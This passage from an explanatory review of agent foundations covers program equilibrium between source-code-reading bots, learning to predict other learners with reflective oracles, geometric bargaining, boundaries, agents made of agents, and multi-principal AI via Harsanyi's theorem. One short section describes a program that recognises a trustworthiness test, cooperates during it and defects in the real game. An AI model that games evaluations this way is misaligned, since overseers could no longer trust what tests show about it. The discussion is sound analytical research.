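Two CUPODs with a limit of ten characters cooperate and get 2 each, whereas two with a very high limit get 1 each, so better reasoning makes both players worse off. But the high-limit pair is not in program equilibrium, since either designer could get 2 by submitting CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Critch and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to assume an equilibrium among designers who can't predict the outcome of even one game. They also suggest that two institutions that trust each other mainly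 because they know little about each other could stop cooperating once they open their records. They recommend that such institutions first adopt a policy of cooperating when they can confirm that the other side will. Institutions don't search through proofs, though, so the theorem applies to them only by analogy.

One of the paper's ten open problems is what happens when DUPOC plays CUPOD with a high limit. Critch and colleagues conjecture that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, because neither finds a proof that would make it do otherwise. The conjecture is hard to prove because a proof would have to show that one program's search fails and that the other program can't prove this failure.

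Another open question is whether a version of PrudentBot with a limit exists. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot because FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and will defect against DefectBot. The second proof needs the extra assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because otherwise PrudentBot couldn't rule out that FairBot would find a false proof that DefectBot cooperates. Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for programs with suitable limits. Eight years later, Critch and colleagues were not sure that existing results in logic were enough to show this.

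### Running the other program

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, describes a program that can simulate its opponent without getting stuck in a loop. With a small probability e, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs play each other, each usually starts a chain of nested simulations, which ends when a program in the chain eventually cooperates immediately. Each earlier program in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate.

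If e = 0.05, each run has a one in twenty chance of being the last, so the chain averages 20 levels (1/0.05), counting the original program. About one chain in 170 has more than 100 levels.

A smaller e makes the chains longer, and a larger one makes the program easier to exploit. With the earlier payoffs, an opponent that cooperates with probability p gets an average of 1 + 2e + (1 − 2e)p. For e = 0.05, that is 1.1 for always defecting and 2 for always cooperating. Cooperating is better as long as e is less than one half.

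Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. His program plays the game only once, and simulations take the place of the earlier rounds. He shows how to turn other repeated-game strategies into programs in the same way, provided they respond only to the opponent's last move.

Programs that simulate can also cooperate with programs that look for proofs. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026), Oesterheld considers a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too." This is easy to prove against his own program, because his program either cooperates at once or copies its opponent. The two programmers could therefore choose different methods without consulting each other and still get 2 each.

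### Three players

With three players, each program has to run two others. If e = 0.05, each run starts an average of 1.9 more, so the tenth generation averages about 600 runs and the total keeps growing. A program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a game in which this fails.

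In their game, players 2 and 3 each choose between giving everyone 3 points and taking 8 for themselves. Player 1 can only transfer 3 points from one of them to the other, or do nothing. If players 2 and 3 both give and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. If only player 2 takes the 8 points, she gets 11. A transfer by player 1 reduces this to 8, which is still more than 6, so to deter her player 3 also has to take, which leaves player 2 with 5. But player 1 has to know whom to punish. If his program simulates only player 2 and she takes the points, it can't determine whether she took them unprovoked or to punish player 3.

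Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program looks for the first number below e. If that is the first number on the list, the program moves immediately. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the list. Suppose the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.03, and e = 0.05. The program runs everyone on the list starting at 0.03, which makes them move immediately, and on the list starting at 0.31, which makes them respond to those moves. It then responds to both rounds. The lists keep getting shorter, so the process ends, and all the programs work from the same simulated history.

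Tennenholtz proved that a set of payoffs is possible in program equilibrium exactly when the players could produce it by choosing their moves independently and everyone gets at least their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most she can secure when everyone else tries to keep her payoff as low as possible. With a shared list, Cooper and colleagues' simulation-based programs can reach every such set of payoffs in which everyone gets strictly more than their minimax payoff. This requires some prior agreement, because all the programs must use the same source of random numbers and exactly the same e. If the values of e differ slightly, the programs still finish, but their play no longer corresponds to a repeated game.

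Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation without a shared list cannot reach all of Tennenholtz's equilibria. Suppose two players can deter Alice from defecting only by punishing her together. Each simulates her with different random numbers, so one program's history may include a defection while the other's shows everyone cooperating. Alice can therefore defect with a small probability and usually avoid a joint punishment. The game with players 1, 2 and 3 doesn't have this problem because the two punishments add up, so player 2 loses the same amount on average whether or not they happen together.

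Cooper and colleagues didn't determine exactly which equilibria are possible without a shared list. In February 2026, Oesterheld told Filan that he thought part of the question was still open even for two players.

### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz's theorem also shows how little program equilibrium predicts. Each player's minimax payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is 1, so many outcomes besides mutual cooperation can be equilibria. Two DefectBots are in equilibrium, since no program gets more than 1 against DefectBot. In an example from Filan's interview, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. With the earlier payoffs, the first gets an average of 1.2 and the second gets 2.4. Programs similar to CliqueBot can enforce this arrangement by defecting against any program that doesn't follow it. The first player accepts it because she would otherwise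 get at most 1.

The same arrangement with the roles reversed is also an equilibrium. If each person submits the program that enforces the equilibrium they prefer, the programs don't match, so both defect and each person gets 1. Letting programs read each other's code therefore doesn't prevent the commitment race that worried Clifton.

FairBot avoids this problem in the prisoner's dilemma because its programmer has chosen which outcome to look for. But many games have several reasonable ways to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programmers in such games face a bargaining problem, which programs like FairBot give them no way to solve. They expect bargaining to be harder still when three agents must divide a prize by majority vote.

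There isn't a best program to recommend either. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues think such opponents are unlikely to arise naturally, but they couldn't turn that into a useful definition of the best program.

Even robustness, the main advantage of FairBot over CliqueBot, has no agreed definition. Oesterheld recalls that a game theorist who saw the work on simulation found this strange. An extra space in the opponent's code clearly shouldn't matter, but it isn't clear how a program should treat an opponent that cooperates 95 per cent of the time, because punishing every lapse would end a good partnership and ignoring lapses would encourage more of them.

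### The cost of looking

So far, reading and analysing the other program has not lowered a player's payoff. Suppose instead that using FairBot lowers its owner's payoff by a small amount c, perhaps to account for computing time, while using CooperateBot or DefectBot does not. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

| Row player's program | Against CooperateBot | Against FairBot | Against DefectBot |
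|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 − c | 2 − c | 1 − c |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Two FairBots are no longer in equilibrium. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so a person who faces FairBot can save c by submitting CooperateBot. But once one person has done this, the other can get 3 by submitting DefectBot. This holds for any positive c. Oesterheld's program has the same weakness, because it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

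If the players may choose only from these three programs and can do so at random, they can still cooperate some of the time. For c = 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which each person submits FairBot half the time, CooperateBot 40 per cent of the time and DefectBot 10 per cent of the time. Everyone gets 1.8 on average. Without the occasional DefectBot, nobody would have a reason to accept the penalty for checking. But this would no longer be an equilibrium if players could also submit PrudentBot, which would get 3 from CooperateBot, 2 from FairBot and 1 from DefectBot, or 2.3 on average. Even if it lost 0.2 for its two searches, it would still get 2.1.

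Two PrudentBots are not in equilibrium either if a second search costs extra, because a person who faces PrudentBot can switch to FairBot, do one search and still get cooperation. Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium unless comparing their code costs more than 1, since each gets 2 minus that cost and any other program gets at most 1 against CliqueBot. Costs therefore favour CliqueBot over PrudentBot, although CliqueBot is more fragile.

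Time limits cause a different problem. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes a program that simulates its opponent for at most one second and defects if it doesn't get an answer. The program would cooperate with any opponent it found to be cooperative, but it may run out of time before it finds out. The same can happen with proofs or any other method that has to stop at some point.

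### Code that others can read and trust

Oesterheld told Filan that trading firms usually don't want competitors to know how their algorithms work, because one firm's gain tends to be another's loss. Firms have more reason to reveal their code when both sides could gain from cooperating, but each must also believe that the code it sees is the code that will run. A player who showed FairBot but secretly ran DefectBot would get 3 instead of 2. If the other side discovers the switch with probability d and defects in response, the cheat gets an average of 3 − 2d. Without a further penalty, honesty gives a higher average only if the other side catches more than half of all switches.

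The code must also be analysable. Cooper and colleagues note that proving what a large neural network will do may be difficult or impossible, which is one reason they prefer simulation. Simulation requires only that each side can run the other's program. They also suggest the theory could apply to language models, with prompts as the programs.

DUPOC defects against any program whose cooperation it can't verify, even one that would have cooperated, so people have some reason to write code that others can analyse. This could help make a population of programs easier to understand. But it would also penalise people whose systems are hard to analyse for reasons unrelated to their intentions.

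Simpler tests are easy to cheat. The forum post discusses checking whether an opponent is trustworthy by running it against CooperateBot. The opponent can read CooperateBot's code, recognise the test, cooperate during it and then defect in the real game. Oesterheld's program avoids this by running the opponent against the program it will face in the real game.

Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They consider the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their theory, followed by the amount of computation it might need. They also don't think the results would be straightforward to apply to governments and companies.

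### From self-reference to strategy

FairBot is strong evidence against the most sweeping version of the logical claim, that solving the listed problems would not help with the missing ones at all. Löb's theorem, which lets two strangers' programs cooperate, also matters for robust delegation because it makes it hard for an agent to trust its successor. Suppose an agent wants to build a successor that acts only on what it can prove. To trust the successor, the agent would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, Löb's theorem implies that the agent can do this only for statements it can already prove itself, which leaves little reason to build a successor. Barasz and colleagues developed their results at a MIRI workshop in 2013, and Filan suspects that this obstacle made researchers think of the theorem when they turned to the prisoner's dilemma,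 although he has never heard any of them confirm it.

The theorems still aren't derived from a theory of embedded agents. Each program receives its opponent's code as a labelled input and acts through a fixed output, much as Alexei does with his video game. Demski and Garrabrant wanted a theory in which other agents are ordinary parts of the world, and Barasz and colleagues note that the world doesn't come with labelled agents. They jokingly describe a cold virus as a CooperateBot, because it could mutate into something worse but doesn't. FairBot would cooperate with the virus, which in their example means infecting your friends. Before an embedded agent could use any of these theorems, it would have to work out which parts of its world are players, and progress on embedded world-models would help with that.

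A better understanding of self-reference would not be enough to ensure a good outcome, though. DUPOC and CUPOD have the same abilities and depend on the same theorem, but two DUPOCs get 2 each and two CUPODs with a high limit get 1 each. A good decision theory could imply that someone who wrote a CUPOD should replace it, since they would get more by doing so. Its implications are less clear for two people who each wrote a DefectBot, because neither can gain by changing only their own program. If they reason alike, they might treat their choices as linked, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, both could understand the game perfectly and still get 1.

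The theorems also take as given who chooses each program and what that person wants. If two owners of a company disagree about what counts as a good outcome, they would have to resolve that disagreement before they could write a FairBot for the company. When two shops use FairBots to fix prices, the outcome also affects their customers, who have no program in the game.

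## Theories of agents that model one another or consist of agents

FairBot can read its opponent's source code, but most agents have to predict what others will do from their past behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant wanted an embedded agent to learn about other agents the same way it learns about anything else. Researchers have shown that an idealised agent can do this. They have made less progress on determining which equilibrium such agents reach, and some now study bargaining or treat whole groups as agents.

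### Learning to predict a learner

Suppose two people play the same game repeatedly. Each assigns probabilities to hypotheses about the other's strategy, updates them after every round and does whatever looks best. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if each initially gave positive probability to the other's actual strategy. "Close" means that, for any ε above zero, the players eventually reach a point where neither could gain more than ε by switching strategies. The players must know their own payoffs and see every move, but they don't need to know each other's payoffs.

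The condition about positive probability is called the grain of truth. It works because a player who gives the truth some probability can't go on being badly surprised. If that probability is one in a thousand, then on average the player's total surprise exceeds that of someone who knew the truth by at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, however long the game lasts.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the example cooperates until a fixed round or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One strategy has no fixed round, so it cooperates for as long as the other player does. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the other is using, the best reply is also one of them, so both players have a grain of truth.

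The theorem doesn't determine whether the players cooperate. Suppose each player thinks the other will either defect from the start or cooperate until provoked by a defection, and values a point in the next round at 0.9 of a point now. With the earlier payoffs, cooperating is better if a player thinks the chance that the other will start by cooperating is above one in nine. Two players who put this chance at 20 per cent will cooperate for ever and get 2 each per round, while two who put it at 5 per cent will defect for ever and get 1 each. Both pairs have a grain of truth and are in equilibrium.

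The set of strategies may also stop containing the best reply if the players add tit for tat to it, as Leike and colleagues point out. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why adding the missing reply doesn't solve the problem. Once the second player considers the new strategy possible, her own best reply may change to one that the first player hasn't considered. If he adds that, his best reply may change too. The players need a set that already contains the best replies to beliefs about which of its strategies the other player uses, and the grain of truth problem is to find a large one.

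If each player runs the other's program, the endless loop of simulations returns. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to deduce which of two cups his opponent has poisoned, and each guess about what his opponent expects leads him to another guess.

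### Matching pennies with an oracle

Vizzini's problem has the same structure as matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point if the coins match, and player 2 wins a point if they differ. If either player's move were certain, the other could exploit it.

Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, let programs learn about each other without running each other. An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers a program's queries. Each query is about whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

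The named program can also use the oracle, which could lead to a paradox. Leike and colleagues consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle's answers are consistent with its rules.

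In matching pennies, let a be the probability that player 1 shows heads and b the probability that player 2 does. Player 1 wins if the coins match, so her chance of winning is b if she shows heads and 1 − b if she shows tails. Her program shows heads if the oracle reports that b is above one half. Player 2 wins if the coins differ, so his program shows heads if the oracle reports that a is below one half.

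If b is above one half, player 1 always shows heads, so player 2 always shows tails and b is 0, which is a contradiction. If b is below one half, player 1 always shows tails, so player 2 always shows heads and b is 1, which is also a contradiction. So b must be one half, and the same reasoning applies to a. The oracle therefore has to answer both players by tossing a fair coin, which gives the game's only Nash equilibrium. We don't need to assume that the players randomise, because they do so as a result of each trying to win.

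### Other agents as part of the environment

Leike and colleagues consider all environments that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can compute. They prove that an agent that acts optimally under a suitable prior over these environments is itself such a program. The agent therefore assigns positive probability to environments that contain other agents like it. The corresponding set of strategies includes every computable strategy, so it is much larger than the set in the prisoner's dilemma example. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs for groups of agents.

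This comes close to what Demski and Garrabrant asked for. An agent need not know which game it is in, how many other players there are, or even whether there are any, because it treats other players as one possible source of its observations.

But agents that don't know the game can play badly even when they accurately predict what happens. In an example from Leike and colleagues, player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever in matching pennies, while player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 could win every round by always showing heads, and player 2 could win every round by showing the opposite of player 1's pattern. Neither tries, because each started out almost certain that any change of routine would bring zero reward forever. Since neither changes routine, they never see evidence that would correct this belief.

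Leike and colleagues use Thompson sampling to avoid the problem. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This makes it try actions it would otherwise avoid. If every agent does this, the probability that each is playing within ε of a best reply approaches 1 in every computable game. But the guarantee covers only the opportunities an agent still has, so if the agent ruins its prospects while exploring, doing nothing useful afterwards may count as a best reply.

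No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable, which means an algorithm can produce guesses that converge on the right answers, although nobody can tell how close a given guess is. Their algorithm works through a list of all possible queries, building a table of approximate answers. At each stage, it adds a query, makes the answers more precise and checks them by running the queried programs for a limited time. If it can't extend the table consistently, it goes back and changes earlier answers.

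### Choosing an oracle

The 2016 paper also stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to agents with a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, point out that the paper didn't prove this or construct the necessary set of strategies, and they do both. Their players start with a belief that gives some weight to every strategy a program with the oracle can compute. If all the players hold this belief about each other and reply optimally, their play in any computable repeated game eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1. The players don't need to know that the others reason in the same way, which the 2016 paper had treated as necessary.

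"Eventually" could be a very long time. With AIXI's weights, the limit on total surprise is ℓ bits for an opponent whose program is ℓ bits long. That limit is reassuring if the program is short, but much less so if the shortest program for the opponent is a million bits long.

These theorems also seem to conflict with older impossibility results. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if one adds a tiny random amount to each payoff in a game like matching pennies, rational players almost never learn to predict each other. A rational player randomises only when two actions have exactly the same value, and the random amounts make that almost impossible. But a player who doesn't randomise is predictable, and an opponent who had learned to predict that player would exploit this. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result because their theory doesn't allow payoffs to be arbitrary real numbers,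 and because the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the values exactly equal. This is a good mathematical answer, but in a real agent small errors would break the ties, and theorems about an exact oracle don't cover that case.

A more serious difficulty is that all the players must use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is critical and hard to justify, but speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

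In the stag hunt, whoever supplies the shared oracle chooses the equilibrium. Each hunter's program queries the oracle about whether hunting the stag is worth more than hunting hares. If the oracle answers yes to both, both hunt the stag and get 1. If it answers no to both, both hunt hares and get 0. The answers are correct in either case. Wyeth and colleagues show that one can extend any consistent set of answers about a closed group of programs to a complete reflective oracle, so both kinds of oracle exist. If the hunters have different oracles, one may hunt the stag alone and lose 1.2.

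### Agents that predict themselves

The players in these games are still only partly embedded in the world, because each is uncertain about everything except its own strategy. Wyeth and colleagues begin to relax this assumption by describing an agent that has to predict its own later moves. Meulemans and colleagues build a theory around this idea. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a "universe" that includes the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions and its observations together.

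An agent's choice can be evidence about what other agents will do. In a twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent knows its opponent is a copy of itself, so if it cooperates, it expects the copy to cooperate too. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating because it favors the action that would lead the agent to expect the best outcome. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes, and recommends defecting because one twin's move has no effect on the other's.

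Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents' hypotheses include the true universe, their behaviour converges to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents do the best they can given how similar they really are. Reaching an embedded equilibrium requires extra conditions, because an agent that never defects doesn't learn what its opponent would have done if the agent had defected. In principle, two unrelated programs could keep cooperating because each mistakes the other for a copy, and two copies could keep defecting because each mistakes the other for a stranger.

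To provide the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues construct an alternative to reflective oracles called the Reflective Universal Inductor, a prediction method that can be used to make consistent predictions about universes containing agents that use the same method. They prove that it exists. But their ideal agent starts with a prior over all computable universes that gives simpler ones more weight, and no computer can calculate such a prior exactly.

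This prior favours universes with similar agents, because describing one program and stating that it occurs twice takes fewer bits than describing two different programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the prior always makes an agent's own behaviour carry some information about its surroundings, which may include other agents. "Embedded Agency" left open why an agent should see a link between its choice and a stranger's, and this result offers an answer.

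"Some information" may be far too little for cooperation, though. Suppose it takes 10 bits to specify that the opponent is a copy. The agent then starts with a probability of about 2^(−10), or one in a thousand, that it is facing one. To reach even odds, the threshold for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent would need to see the opponent match its behaviour about ten times in situations where a stranger would match it only half the time.

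The grain of truth problem is the clearest example for the logical claim, since solving this listed problem also gives a result about strategic interaction. Kalai and Lehrer had already connected accurate prediction with Nash equilibrium, and reflective oracles provide the accurate prediction. But the equilibrium may be mutual defection, and which equilibrium the agents reach can depend on their priors or on the oracle. Each agent also starts with its own reward, so the theorems don't cover what an agent should do if two people want different things from it.

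### Bargaining with geometric means

Garrabrant, who co-wrote "Embedded Agency", turned to bargaining four years later in *Geometric Rationality* (2022). The title refers to a group of techniques that tend to maximise the geometric expectation of some quantity. Ordinary expectation multiplies each possible value by its probability and adds the results. Geometric expectation raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. For equal chances of 1 and 9, the ordinary expectation is 5 and the geometric expectation is √(1 × 9), or 3. If any value with positive probability is zero, the geometric expectation is also zero.

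Nash bargaining, one of his techniques, could help with equilibrium selection. It chooses the outcome with the largest product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 without an agreement. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so the product is (2 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 1. The lopsided program equilibrium, in which one player gets 1.2 and the other 2.4, has a product of 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28. Nash bargaining therefore selects mutual cooperation. In the stag hunt, it selects hunting the stag.

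Garrabrant also applies the method to conflicts within one person. In his example, someone divides their time between playing video games and trying to save the world. They may be in any of five kinds of world. Effort is twice as likely to succeed in the second kind as in the first, three times as likely in the third, and so on. The part of the person that wants to save the world has two thirds of the power, and the part that wants to play has one third.

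The best bargain maximizes S² × G, where S is the total value of the effort and G is the time left for games. Working in the last three kinds of world and playing in the first two gives (3 + 4 + 5)² × 2 = 288. Working in the last four gives (2 + 3 + 4 + 5)² × 1 = 196, and working in only the last two gives (4 + 5)² × 3 = 243. The number of points that saving the world is worth doesn't affect the choice, because multiplying one side's utilities by a constant multiplies every product by the same factor. If the person added the two utilities instead, a large enough value for saving the world would leave no time for games.

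Garrabrant wants to fill a gap in the theory of rationality. He thinks people often distrust sensible ways of deciding because, under the standard theory, only maximising ordinary expected utility is rational. That theory rests on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and he rejects one of them, the independence axiom.

Suppose two friends are choosing between the beach and the mountains. One gets utility 1 from the beach and 0 from the mountains, and the other gets the reverse. If they rank options by the geometric mean of their expected utilities, either trip scores 0 and a coin toss between them scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so together they strictly prefer the toss. An agent that maximises expected utility can never prefer a lottery to every outcome it might produce, because the lottery's expected utility is a weighted average of the outcomes' utilities.

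The main objection is that such preferences are unstable. Once the coin has chosen the beach, the friends would prefer to toss again under the same formula. Garrabrant answers that the friends agree on a policy, so they have to stick to it, much as Alice has to keep her commitment when she holds a Low card. A defender of the axiom could also count a beach trip chosen by a fair toss as a different outcome from one that a friend imposed, and then the friends' preference would not violate the axiom.

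The choice of fallback matters more in strategic interaction. *unpacking geometric rationality*, a later reconstruction of the idea, notes that Garrabrant's products assume a fallback of zero for everyone. Suppose two players divide 10 points and both get 0 if they disagree. Nash bargaining gives them 5 each. If the first player can credibly threaten to lower the second's fallback to −4, the product becomes x × (14 − x), where x is the first player's share. This is largest at x = 7, so the first player gains 2 points from the threat. Nash bargaining therefore can't pick an outcome until something else determines which threats count.

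### Boundaries as a starting point

A boundary could settle this by ruling out fallbacks in which one player damages what belongs to the other. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) calls boundaries a key concept missing from utility theory. The index to his *«Boundaries» Sequence* links this gap in the foundations of game theory to gaps in AI alignment and to existential risk.

Critch uses "boundary" to mean roughly a membrane in a general sense, a layer that physically or mentally separates a living system from its surroundings. He later made this more precise by dividing the world into an inside, an outside and a boundary between them. The boundary perfectly blocks influence from the outside if knowing the outside's present state would not help you predict what the inside will do next, given the present state of the inside and the boundary. If it would help, the amount of extra information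 measures how much the outside influences the inside. A similar quantity measures the inside's influence on the outside.

In the division of 10 points, respecting boundaries would keep the second player's fallback at 0, and each player would get 5. Boundaries also capture a distinction that a utility function leaves out. Someone who hits you and someone who declines to trade with you may leave you worse off by the same number of points, but most people treat the two very differently.

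Some readers doubt that ordinary respect for other people's autonomy needs a formal theory. A harder problem is that people constantly affect each other in small ways. In the example of the hundred companies, each expansion takes only 0.1 points from every group of owners. A rule against any boundary crossing would forbid every expansion, along with most of ordinary life, while a rule that tolerated crossings of 0.1 points would allow all hundred and leave every group 5 points worse off. Boundaries don't help much with collusion either, because two shops that fix their prices haven't entered anyone's territory.

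### Agents made of agents

Other researchers want a theory in which a group can itself be an agent. Jan Kulveit leads a research group on the alignment of complex systems. In the 2024 interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan describes its subject as the mathematics of systems composed of both humans and AIs. Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with the AI model Claude, is about systems with at least two layers that are useful to think of as agents. He calls the larger agent a superagent and its members subagents. His test for agency, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is whether treating something as having beliefs and goals helps you predict it. A university's tea appreciation society could pass this test, although it is a weak agent and far less capable than its members.

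Kulveit claims that AI safety lacks a good mathematical formalism for agents made up of other agents. He wants an expressive formalism that describes agents in terms of their intentions and uses the same kind of object for every layer, so that a superagent can also be a subagent of something larger. He doesn't claim to have a theory that meets these requirements.

One objection is that only the agent at the top needs to be aligned. The tea society is a good reply, because it shows that a superagent isn't necessarily in charge. A second objection is that economics and political science manage with many partial models and may not need a single formalism. Even if they don't, it may be useful to know when a group of agents counts as one agent, because work on both emergent agency and subsystem alignment depends on the answer.

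Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research, makes a similar complaint in describing the projects he supervises for MATS, a research training programme. He writes that existing frameworks are poor at describing agents that recursively model, merge with or threaten each other. He is looking for a scale-free theory, one that applies at many levels, from the parts of a mind to a society. Agents are usually defined by their beliefs and goals, but his proposal, coalitional agency, defines an agent as a set of cooperating subagents.

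Ngo draws on geometric rationality and on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts partly to make its own predictions come true. He thinks active inference still needs a way to describe conflict between goals within one agent, because the biggest obstacle to achieving a goal is often the agent's other goals. He also suggests a new approach to the problem of the five- and ten-dollar bills, in which one subagent could work out the value of taking the five and another the value of taking the ten. Whether the agent chose well would then depend on how the two subagents reasoned about each other. This would turn a puzzle from "Embedded Agency" into a multi-agent problem, reversing the direction of the earlier results.

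Critics argue that coalitional agency needs much more mathematics before it counts as a theory. They also question whether a coalition would last, since its members might pick a leader at random and become an ordinary agent with one set of goals. Defenders answer that this would usually lose the gains from compromise. If two subagents each get 1 from their own plan, 0 from the other's and 0.8 from a compromise, a random leader gives each 0.5 on average. That is a good reason not to choose a leader at random, but it doesn't show that the coalition is stable, because a subagent that could seize control would still get 1.

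There is also a trade-off between generality and detail. A theory that covers every scale might explain why ants in the same colony cooperate, since natural selection acts on the colony as a whole, but it would probably be much less useful for explaining how millions of unrelated people build a country with a space programme.

Very few people are working on these questions. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* groups Ngo and Kulveit with several other people and organisations under one research agenda, and estimates that the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers work on it. The slow progress so far is therefore only weak evidence that the problems are intractable.

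Even a complete theory of coalitions would mainly describe how groups behave. We might use it to predict which of two principals will get their way, but not to decide what an AI system should do to treat them fairly.

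## Theorems about AI systems that serve several people

Economists studied how to decide on behalf of people who disagree long before anyone built an AI system to do it. Critch extended one of their theorems to machines while he was a research fellow at MIRI, which announced the result in January 2017 in a post called *New paper*. Demski and Garrabrant published their list almost two years later, and it has no entry for several principals.

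### A fixed weighted sum

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The robot maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with a weight of w on Alice's and 1 − w on Bob's. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30w, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − w), and splitting it scores 20. The robot splits the cake if w is between one third and two thirds. Otherwise it gives the whole cake to the person with more weight.

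In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. The conditions are that each member and the group as a whole maximise expected utility, and that the group goes along with its members whenever they all agree. In Critch and Russell's version for machines, if the principals share the same beliefs, a system's policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises the expected value of some fixed weighted sum of the principals' utility functions.

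The proof is mostly geometry. Each policy is a point on a graph with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. The system can choose between policies at random, so the points fill a convex shape. At any Pareto optimal point, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it, and the line's slope gives the weights.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a system that maximises one player's utility and ignores the other's is also Pareto optimal. Harsanyi himself argued for equal weights. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) summarises his reasoning as a veil of ignorance, behind which a decision-maker should consider themselves equally likely to be any of the people affected. But equal weights mean little unless the utilities are on a common scale. Doubling all of Alice's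 utilities would leave her preferences unchanged but make them count for twice as much.

Pivato and Tchouante (2024) call Harsanyi's theorem the foundational result for collective decisions that are both rational and democratic. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses it to argue against adding a term for equality to the utility function of an AI that serves everyone, on the grounds that the axioms are more trustworthy than the intuition in favor of equality. Garrabrant's example of two friends who prefer a coin toss to either trip is a counterexample for anyone who shares their preference.

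### When the principals predict different things

Now suppose that Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red and 10 per cent sure it will be green, while Bob's probabilities are the reverse. Neither cares about the colour. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 each would get from splitting it. Critch and Russell prove that no robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum after seeing the cake can give them both 27.

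They also prove what a Pareto optimal system has to do instead. It must use each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that principal. It must also multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that the principal gave to what the system has since observed:

new weight of principal j ∝ starting weight of j × probability j gave to the observations

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gives rain a 90 per cent probability while Bob gives it 10 per cent. If it rains, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. If they repeat these forecasts for each of the next two days, whatever the earlier weather, and it rains on both, the ratio becomes 729 to 1. Each dry day would divide the ratio by nine.

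The rule also shows when betting on the cake's colour is worthwhile. After a red cake, Alice has 90 per cent of the weight, which is more than two thirds, so she gets everything. If she had been only 60 per cent sure of red and Bob 60 per cent sure of green, she would have 60 per cent of the weight after a red cake, and the robot would split it. Both would prefer this, because the bet would then be worth only 18 to each of them.

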